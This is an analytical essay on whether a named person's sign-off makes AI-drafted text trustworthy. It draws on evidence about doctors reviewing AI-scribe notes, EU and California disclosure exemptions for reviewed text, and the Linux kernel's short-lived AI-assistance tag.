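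## What does a doctor's signature promise about notes that software wrote?

An engineer has to help shape a design before sealing it. A doctor who signs a visit note has nearly always met that standard, because she was in the room. She can check the draft against her own memory, whether a person or software wrote it, so her signature should be good evidence that the note is right, as long as she reads it before she forgets the visit.

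Doctors don't always read what they sign. They have dictated notes for decades, first to typists and later to speech-recognition software, and some have added a notice that the text might contain errors. Insurers, lawyers and regulators had formed a view of these notices well before AI began writing whole notes.

### "Dictated but not read"

Suppose a hospital doctor dictates a letter about a patient's heart medicine. Before she reads the typed version, it goes to the family doctor marked "dictated but not read". The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which advises doctors on legal risks, gives two good reasons for this notice in *Dictated but not read* (2016). The family doctor gets the letter without delay, and he knows its author hasn't checked the typing, so he can phone her if an error could have serious consequences.

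The notice helps the author much less. If a typing error harms the patient, a court could hold her to a high standard because she knew that colleagues would rely on a letter she had not read, and it is unlikely to accept convenience as an excuse. The family doctor might also be sued for relying on a letter he knew she had not read, so the notice can add a second defendant without releasing the first. If the author tells the court that the letter is wrong, the judge may hold that against her too.

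Notices about speech recognition leave even more to the reader. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, quotes one that ends, "Read the chart carefully and recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred." Context can help a reader catch "cereal" in place of "serial", but not a wrong number that is plausible. The Joint Commission describes a case in which a dictated discharge summary, sent abroad for editing, gave a diabetic's insulin dose as 80 units instead of 8. A nurse copied the dose for a rehabilitation hospital, and the patient died. A jury awarded the family $140 million in punitive damages. Some diabetics take 80 units, so the context might not have revealed the mistake.

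Other notices were plain denials of fault, such as "I am not responsible for errors due to transcription." WPS, a contractor for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, replied that such disclaimers "do not remove that responsibility". The law firm Horty Springer (2016), which quotes the guidance, thinks that they probably make things worse. An injured patient can present the notice as a sign that the doctor was too busy or too unconcerned to check, and it also shows that she knew errors were likely. (The firm's other evidence, a message-board post about what malpractice lawyers think, is thin.)

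Another Medicare contractor doesn't accept "Signed but not read" as a signature, according to CGS's *SIGNATURES*, and Medicare doesn't pay for services without a proper one. This stops doctors from using the notice as a substitute for reading. But a doctor who admits she hasn't read a note may lose the payment she would get if she signed it unread and kept quiet.

"Created with voice recognition software" describes what produced the words. If it appears on every note, readers will soon ignore it. "Dictated but not read" is more useful to the next clinician because it shows whether the author has checked the words, and the author can remove it after checking them. Some authors never do, as CMPA points out, and then the notice stays in the record indefinitely.

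### What review removed

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 notes from 2016 with the original recordings. The Joint Commission, citing the study, gives error rates of 7.4 per 100 words before review and 0.4 per 100 after a documentation specialist had edited the text. The researchers also examined the final versions that doctors signed, and counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care.

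| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 7.4 | 468 | 138 of 217 |
| After a transcriptionist edited it | 0.4 | 41 | 32 of 217 |
| After the doctor signed it | 0.3 | 21 | 17 of 217 |

Transcriptionists removed about nine in ten of the clinically significant errors. Doctors removed about half of the rest and signed notes that still contained the other half. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, since the transcriptionists had probably caught the easy errors. Delay may also have contributed to the doctors' misses, since the typical note waited almost a day for a signature, and one waited 146 days.

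*For the record*, a review of newer documentation tools, credits human review with cutting the share of notes with errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is correct, but most of the reduction came from transcriptionists, and a doctor who uses an AI scribe normally has no transcriptionist.

### From recording to signature

An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, describes how the software records the conversation, picks out the medical information and enters a draft in the patient's record, sometimes with suggested billing codes. The doctor then reviews, edits and signs the draft.

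Older speech recognition software transcribes the words a doctor chooses, but an AI scribe also selects what to include in the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* therefore warns against applying findings about the older software directly to AI scribes.

The signature's official meaning has hardly changed. *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Because of the "or", a doctor could arguably sign without knowing what the note contains. CGS (2012) is more specific: by signing, the doctor affirms that the note adequately documents the care. That is a claim about the visit, so it is true or false regardless of who drafted the note.

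In July 2025 CMS clarified that a clinician must sign records transcribed by AI or dictation software, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. TMLT cites similar guidance from the national federation of state medical boards that doctors are fully responsible for their records, however they produced them, and should avoid automatic signatures.

Medicare has been less interested in marks. The 2024 fact sheet told doctors who use a scribe that they didn't need to document who had transcribed the entry. (CGS had earlier cautioned that a rule excusing scribes from signing did not excuse doctors from noting that they had used one.)

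Most of the recent guidance on disclosure is about telling patients. TMLT recommends explaining the AI scribe in plain language and getting consent. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, a law firm's guide from May 2026, reports that some states require both spoken and written consent before a professional uses AI to record or transcribe therapy. California also requires a notice on AI-written clinical messages that no licensed professional has reviewed. These rules let patients decide whether to accept AI recording, but a specialist who opens the note six months later may never learn that an AI drafted it.

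The specialist may also read an AI summary instead of the note. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written material to older hospital records and had language models summarise them. Tentative diagnoses that the records didn't support passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect them. A notice at the foot of the original note would help the specialist only if the summary repeated it.

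A mark on the doubtful words would be more useful than a general label such as "AI-drafted", which doesn't tell a doctor which line to doubt. Some of the transcriptionists' notes in the study by Zhou and colleagues had question marks where a word was unintelligible. AI scribes can instead write something false without marking the doubt. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a cancer drug. When another patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

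### Does signing mean checking?

Fox and colleagues found at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, counting only failures that remained after AI models reviewed them with instructions to reject any that were doubtful. Under a more lenient standard for what counted, 97% of a sample of the notes had something to correct. Access to patient records, which the scribes did not have, might have prevented some of the errors, such as invented names.

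Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor who reads such a note carefully will know that she examined nobody, but she could easily miss the error if she is skimming for odd words, because an examination is a normal part of a good note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors using a scribe in Dutch report that it turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), which anyone would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a heart patient's note, which is much easier to miss.

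Fox and colleagues suspect that fluent errors like these survive review, but didn't measure what doctors catch. Other studies show that doctors check, though unevenly. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 visits and found that clinicians mostly changed facts. Edits to orders such as lab tests (40.0%) and to prescriptions (27.3%) were far more common than edits to style (7.2%). In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and malpractice said they put more effort into corrections. These are self-reports, but they support the idea that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result.

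Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors who tried an AI scribe in California in 2024. Of 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% went into the record unchanged. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the scribe's words, while another changed 69.3%.

A doctor may read a note and leave it unedited. The doctors also assessed 356 drafts and found nothing wrong with 68% of them. But they judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose. The assessments and the editing data came from different sets of notes, so the study can't show whether any dangerous drafts went through unchanged. The 5.3% also excludes any errors the doctors overlooked.

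British family doctors also differ in how much they correct AI-written notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

Doctors seem to add more than they remove. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that, across 248 drafts, they added a median of 50 words per draft and deleted a median of none. Perhaps the drafts contained few false statements, or perhaps doctors find it easier to add something they remember than to notice a sentence that shouldn't be there. *For the record*, however, suggests that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is missing. The emergency doctors evidently spotted many, but it isn't clear how many they missed.

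Careful checking also uses up the time that scribes are supposed to save. A large American study described in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* associated AI scribes with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled visits. A doctor who saw 16 patients in that time would save one minute per patient, and would lose that saving if she spent one more minute checking each note. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

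Doctors would miss some errors however carefully they read the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe's notes repeated 11 of them, and the other's repeated 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same wrong translation, so the note would match her memory. She would probably have made the same mistake writing the note herself.

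### Drafts of messages to patients

Some hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' written questions. Clinicians can ignore these drafts, and in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. Clinicians may ignore drafts partly because correcting them takes time, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes.

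Clinicians seem to choose the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker and found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in the rest. But errors of clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. For example, a draft might be polite and accurate but fail to tell a patient with worrying symptoms to seek urgent care, which leaves no wrong sentence for the clinician to correct.

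### Are doctors "liability sinks"?

Critics of medical AI worry that doctors will become "liability sinks", taking the legal blame for systems they can't inspect. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but it concerns who gets sued.

AI scribes give the critics some support. A doctor can't see how the software turned a conversation into a note. Healthcare Dive points out that a scribe can produce a different note each time from the same visit and resolves unclear remarks without alerting the doctor. Even Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they tested.

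Regulation can add to the doctor's burden. According to Fox and colleagues, a software scribe that summarises a visit is not a medical device in Great Britain if its summary is for a clinician to review. The maker then does not have to follow the rules for medical devices, and the doctor is expected to catch the errors.

But a doctor can find a wrong dose without understanding the software, just as the pump firm's manager can notice the €41 mistake without understanding language models. The liability-sink argument would be stronger for an AI that predicts a patient's risk from data the doctor can't weigh herself. For scribes, the argument is most convincing when the doctor could not have known about the error, as with the interpreter's mistakes, or when her employer gave her no time to check the note.

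Even a careful doctor will miss some errors. Suppose she sees 16 patients a day for 20 days a month, and 5.3% of the 320 drafts contain a potentially serious error, as in the California study. If she corrects nine in ten of those roughly 17 drafts, about two still reach the record each month. In a hospital with 300 such doctors, about 500 do. If the software kept confusing the same two drugs, no single doctor could tell from her two drafts, but the hospital could find out by auditing notes, and the maker could fix it.

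This is a good reason to hold hospitals and software makers responsible as well, and the law allows for it. In its guide, Foley & Lardner stresses that technology does not remove the health care organisation's own responsibility, and expects liability to depend often on whether the organisation defined the tool's role clearly and required "meaningful human review". For makers, the nearest precedent may be the transcriptionist. CMPA thinks that a transcriptionist who carelessly mistypes a dictation will probably share responsibility for the resulting injury, and a patient's lawyer could argue the same about a company whose software invents an allergy.

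Nobody can be sure how courts will divide the blame. Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case about an AI scribe in 2026, although such cases often take years to emerge. Even if the hospital or the software's maker pays part of the damages, the doctor still had a duty to read what she signed.

The emphasis on review could even shift more of the blame onto doctors. A hospital might require doctors to review every note, then schedule patients so tightly that they can't. After an injury, it would cite the policy against the doctor. A review requirement is meaningful only if doctors are given time for the review. Evidence that the doctor had used that time would also help her, if juries think like the mock jurors who were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan twice.

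According to Foley & Lardner, a single visit recorded by an AI scribe can leave behind an audio file, a transcript, a summary, a draft and system logs. The audio can show whether the doctor said 8 units or 80, and comparing the draft with the signed note can show what she changed. Hospitals have reasons to delete recordings early, including privacy and storage costs. But malpractice claims often arrive years after the visit, and a doctor without the audio by then may be unable to prove that the scribe misheard her.

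A hospital can also use these records before anyone is hurt. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes doctors leave unedited, to see whether they are becoming less vigilant. If a doctor has signed 300 drafts in a row without changing a word, the hospital can ask her why. A hospital that has these figures but never looks at them will have trouble arguing that the doctor alone was at fault.

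## Should an AI mark replace a named person's sign-off or accompany it?

American doctors have to sign their notes whether or not an AI drafted them, and Medicare's rules contain little about AI marks. Some rules that do require a mark drop that requirement once a person has checked the work, while others keep it and also require someone to sign.

### The EU's exception for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission gives examples such as a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council and a weather service's storm warning. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels, or the valve letter, because private business correspondence doesn't count as published.

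A publisher can leave the label off if both someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

The guidelines require reviewers to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance of the text, including at least checking the facts. An editor who exercises control instead must have the power to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. It is not enough to have a spelling check, "cursory editorial approval", a check by another AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applied to this text.

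The exception also covers only the version that the reviewer saw. If an editor approves an article and an AI tool then rewrites it for the newspaper's app, the app version needs a label or its own review. An engineer would still find this test lenient, because a reviewer can start after the text is finished, while an engineer's responsible charge begins much earlier.

Editorial responsibility is less personal than a sign-off. Publishers should publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds it, but the holder can be a company or a job title, and the details can appear in a website's terms and conditions. A reader who spots a false claim can find out whom to complain to, but not who checked the article. A publisher could meet this condition once for an entire website, whereas an engineer has to seal each set of plans.

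The exception doesn't cover deepfakes. A newspaper that makes and publishes one has to disclose it even if the editor-in-chief has reviewed all of it. This makes sense because an editor can't make a fake recording genuine the way they can correct a false article. The exception also doesn't remove the AI provider's duty to add a machine-readable mark, although that mark may be lost when the content enters the newspaper's publishing system.

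### California's exception for patient messages

California has a similar rule for health care, AB 3030, which the governor signed in September 2024. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. According to Wrigley's *California AB 3030*, each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email, stays visible throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills don't need the notice. Licensed facilities face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

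The provider can drop both the notice and the instructions if a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed" the message. Lawmakers added this exemption while the bill was under discussion, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis*. But the same analysis describes a notice telling patients that AI generated a written message and that a human reviewed it. That description may be left over from an earlier version of the bill, since reviewed messages no longer need a notice. Such a notice would have been a reasonable alternative to the exemption, because patients would have learned both facts.

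The wording Wrigley quotes sets no minimum for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to sign. A nurse who spent five seconds on a draft could claim to have read it. If the message went out under her name, her name would work much like a signature, but the exemption doesn't require the message to carry it.

### Why an either-or rule can be better for readers

A patient who gets a message about her test results probably cares less about who typed it than about whether a clinician has reviewed it. She can tell from an either-or label, at least if everyone follows the rule, because the label appears only on messages that no clinician has reviewed.

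A reader learns less from an AI label if it appears on everything AI touched. Suppose a news site publishes 1,000 articles, 700 of them drafted by AI. Editors properly review 600 of those 700, and nobody reviews the other 100. If the site has to label all 700, a labeled article has a one-in-seven chance of being unchecked. Under an either-or rule, where each article carries either an editor's sign-off or an AI label, only the 100 unchecked articles are labeled.

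An either-or rule also gives publishers a reason to review the text, because readers tend to trust labelled work less and a review lets the publisher remove the label. If the label has to stay after a review, publishers lose that incentive.

These advantages depend on honest reviews. Suppose the site's editors glance at 50 of the 100 unchecked articles and count them as reviewed. The site now has 950 articles without a label: 300 by humans, 600 that editors checked and 50 that they only glanced at. An auditor who finds an error in one of them can't tell from the page which group it belongs to.

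Anyone can see whether an article has a label, but only the publisher knows how carefully an editor read it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to have policies for human review and make sure someone holds editorial responsibility, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Media companies may rely on their existing procedures. But a policy doesn't prove anyone applied it to a particular article, so a regulator would have to ask for better evidence.

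### A mark and a signature on the same patch

The Linux kernel's original policy required both an "Assisted-by" line for the AI tool and a "Signed-off-by" line from a human (Tom's Hardware, *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot*, April 2026).

The sign-off is much older than the AI tools. Kernel developers introduced the certificate behind it, the Developer Certificate of Origin, in 2004, after a company called SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. By adding the line, a contributor certifies one of three things:

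1. She wrote the code, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
2. She based it on earlier work whose licence allows her to submit it.
3. Someone else who certified one of these things gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

She also agrees that the project may keep a public record of her sign-off indefinitely.

By signing the certificate, a contributor therefore doesn't vouch that the code works. The duty to review AI-generated code comes instead from the Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants. The certificate is also awkward to apply when a model wrote a whole patch (a proposed change to the code), because the contributor may struggle to say that she wrote part of it, and the model can't certify anything.

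The developer Christian Brauner wrote a July 2026 patch to shorten the AI tag to "LLM", and Corbet posted it for discussion. The patch carried sign-offs from both men and "Reviewed-by" lines from three other developers. From these lines, an auditor could see who wrote the change, who passed it on and who had reviewed it.

A person's sign-off is less useful if that person doesn't answer questions about the work. Corbet described a newcomer who sent in a large batch of machine-generated documentation and went silent when reviewers asked sharp questions. Under the kernel's guidelines on generated content, contributors should understand everything they submit and be ready to respond to reviewers. Maintainers, the developers who decide which patches to accept, can enforce this without knowing whether an AI was involved, because they can refuse any patch that nobody will defend.

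### Disclosed, but not an author

Scholarly journals also commonly ask for both an AI mark and a named person's sign-off. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper and to describe it in the paper, for example in the acknowledgements if the AI helped with the writing. It also says journals should not list a chatbot as an author.

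The committee expects every author to have contributed substantially, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for the work. A language model could arguably do the writing, but it can't answer for the data if someone challenges them two years later. The rule also stops the human authors from using the model as an excuse. Co-authors often divide up the work, so if ChatGPT were the fourth author of a paper, the other three could say that a mistake was in its part.

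A participant in the kernel debate mentioned a similar policy at Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many computers. Contributors must disclose AI help, but they may not list an AI as a co-author or add an "Assisted-by" line.

### What each rule costs a publisher

Suppose a publisher has an AI-drafted article about a medicine recall. Labelling it would cost €40, mainly because some readers would trust the article less and leave. Reviewing it would cost €60 of an editor's time. If the rule requires only one of the two, the publisher saves €20 by labelling the article and not reviewing it.

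If readers dislike labels so much that adding one costs the publisher €100, the publisher will pay for the review and leave the label off. Readers get a checked article, but the page doesn't record that AI was used. If the model later turns out to invent dosages, outsiders can't easily find the other articles it drafted.

A rule that requires both avoids these gaps but makes honesty more expensive.

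| | Label costs €40, review costs €60 | Label costs €100, review costs €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Either-or rule: cheapest lawful choice | Label only, €40 | Review only, €60 |
| Both required: cost of obeying | €100 | €160 |
| Both required: saving from hiding the AI but still reviewing | €40 | €100 |

The bottom row assumes that the publisher has to review every article. If only AI-drafted articles needed a review, a publisher that hid its use of AI could skip the review and save the full €100 or €160. A rule that requires both a mark and a sign-off therefore works better if the sign-off applies to all work. Kernel contributors have to sign off on every patch, so they can't avoid it by hiding their use of AI.

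Publishers can cheat on an either-or rule too, by claiming a review that never happened. This saves them €40 at the lower label price and €60 at the higher one.

If the article is wrong, a label doesn't exempt anyone from other laws, such as those on defamation. The European Commission says a labelled deepfake can still be illegal, for instance as misleading advertising. The Munich court ordered Google to stop making false accusations even though the AI Overview had a label.

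The cost of a label can change the publisher's choice under a rule that requires either a label or a review. Suppose an unreviewed article has a 5% chance of containing an error that costs the publisher €1,000, and a €60 review catches four in five such errors. Reviewing without labelling then costs an average of €70 (€60 plus €10 for errors). If the label is free, labelling without reviewing costs an average of €50, so the publisher will label. If the label costs €40, that average rises to €90, so the publisher will review.

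If courts treated the label as a partial excuse and halved what the publisher had to pay for errors, labelling would cost only €65 and the publisher would stop reviewing. An either-or rule is therefore more likely to produce reviewed text if courts reject the label as an excuse.

### Why the kernel dropped its mark

The kernel's tag shows what can happen when AI use is easy to hide. On 1 July 2026, Corbet counted 706 changes with the tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac reported that about 10% of the 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3 had the tag.

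Nobody knows how many of the untagged changes involved AI. If the true share of AI-assisted changes in Linux 7.3 was 40%, contributors tagged one in four of them. The increase in the tagged share from 5% to 10% could mean that people had become more honest about using AI, or that they were using it more.

Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. The original rule, which Jeff Layton proposed deleting, warned that omitting the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work", but admitting AI use could also hurt a patch. In the discussion Corbet started, another developer predicted that people would be less open if the tag led to a worse reception, and someone else worried about a "witch trial" if maintainers challenged people who denied using AI.

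Brauner thought most people outside the core group wouldn't disclose AI use. If he was right, the tagged changes came mostly from the people who knew the project best, and such selective marking can mislead an auditor.

Some maintainers disliked the tag. Corbet reported that at least one removed it from patches before accepting them, and Brauner complained that the kernel's permanent history was turning into free advertising for AI companies. His shorter tag avoided the advertising but also left out the model's name.

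It was also unclear what counted as assistance. Jori Koolstra asked whether the project would also tag patches that an AI had only reviewed. By October the project was using AI for code reviews, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). If a review counted as assistance, many patches could need the tag, and maintainers would learn little from it about any one of them.

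Corbet had argued in July that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. In October the developer Laurent Pinchart said that clear expectations were still necessary even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that developers should understand their code, whatever tools they used, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a compiler translates a programmer's decisions into machine instructions, while an LLM makes some of those decisions. But his main point is a good argument for the sign-off, which applies to the programmer whichever tool they use.

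By November the section on the tag had disappeared from the Linux kernel documentation, but the ban on AI sign-offs remained.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now prefer that the contributor explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, objects that nobody will easily be able to tell whether an AI introduced a later defect. This is mostly right, because although the mailing list's archive keeps the letters, an auditor would have to match them to the changes one by one and could no longer search the code's history for a tag.

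LPAR also argues that companies could ignore Linux's licence if nobody can tell which parts humans wrote, because American copyright law doesn't protect AI-generated material. The risk seems exaggerated for a project with decades of human-written code, though it could become a problem for newer parts.

The kernel is only one project, and its maintainers couldn't reliably catch people who left out the tag. A journal that can retract a paper, or an employer that keeps its own logs, might get better compliance. Still, the kernel's developers gave up the tag and kept the sign-off, which they could enforce.

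### Checking whether publishers comply

It is too early to judge the EU's exception, because Article 50(4) has applied only since August 2026. Compliance will also be difficult to measure. An unlabelled AI-written article isn't necessarily a violation, since an editor may have reviewed it, and even a perfect AI detector couldn't show whether one had. California has the same problem with patient messages. A lack of obvious violations is therefore weak evidence that an either-or rule is working.

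A regulator could pick 100 unlabelled articles and ask the publishers who reviewed each one, when, and what the reviewer checked. Publishers with a sign-off for each article could answer within minutes, while those with only a general policy could not, giving the regulator good reason to doubt their reviews. So even a rule that lets review replace the label works better with a named person's sign-off, although the EU's guidelines don't require one.

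The same file could record which AI tool drafted the article. Readers wouldn't see this, so the publisher wouldn't lose their trust. If the record cost €2, a publisher that had to review every article and keep the record would pay €62, compared with €100 for a review and a public label. Hiding the AI would save only €2. The regulator could still require a public label on anything that nobody had reviewed, since that is when readers most need the warning.

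Readers who want to know about AI use for other reasons, such as preferring to pay for human writing, would no longer be told. Outside researchers would also lose the public marks they now use to count AI-written work and trace its defects, unless publishers gave them access to the files.
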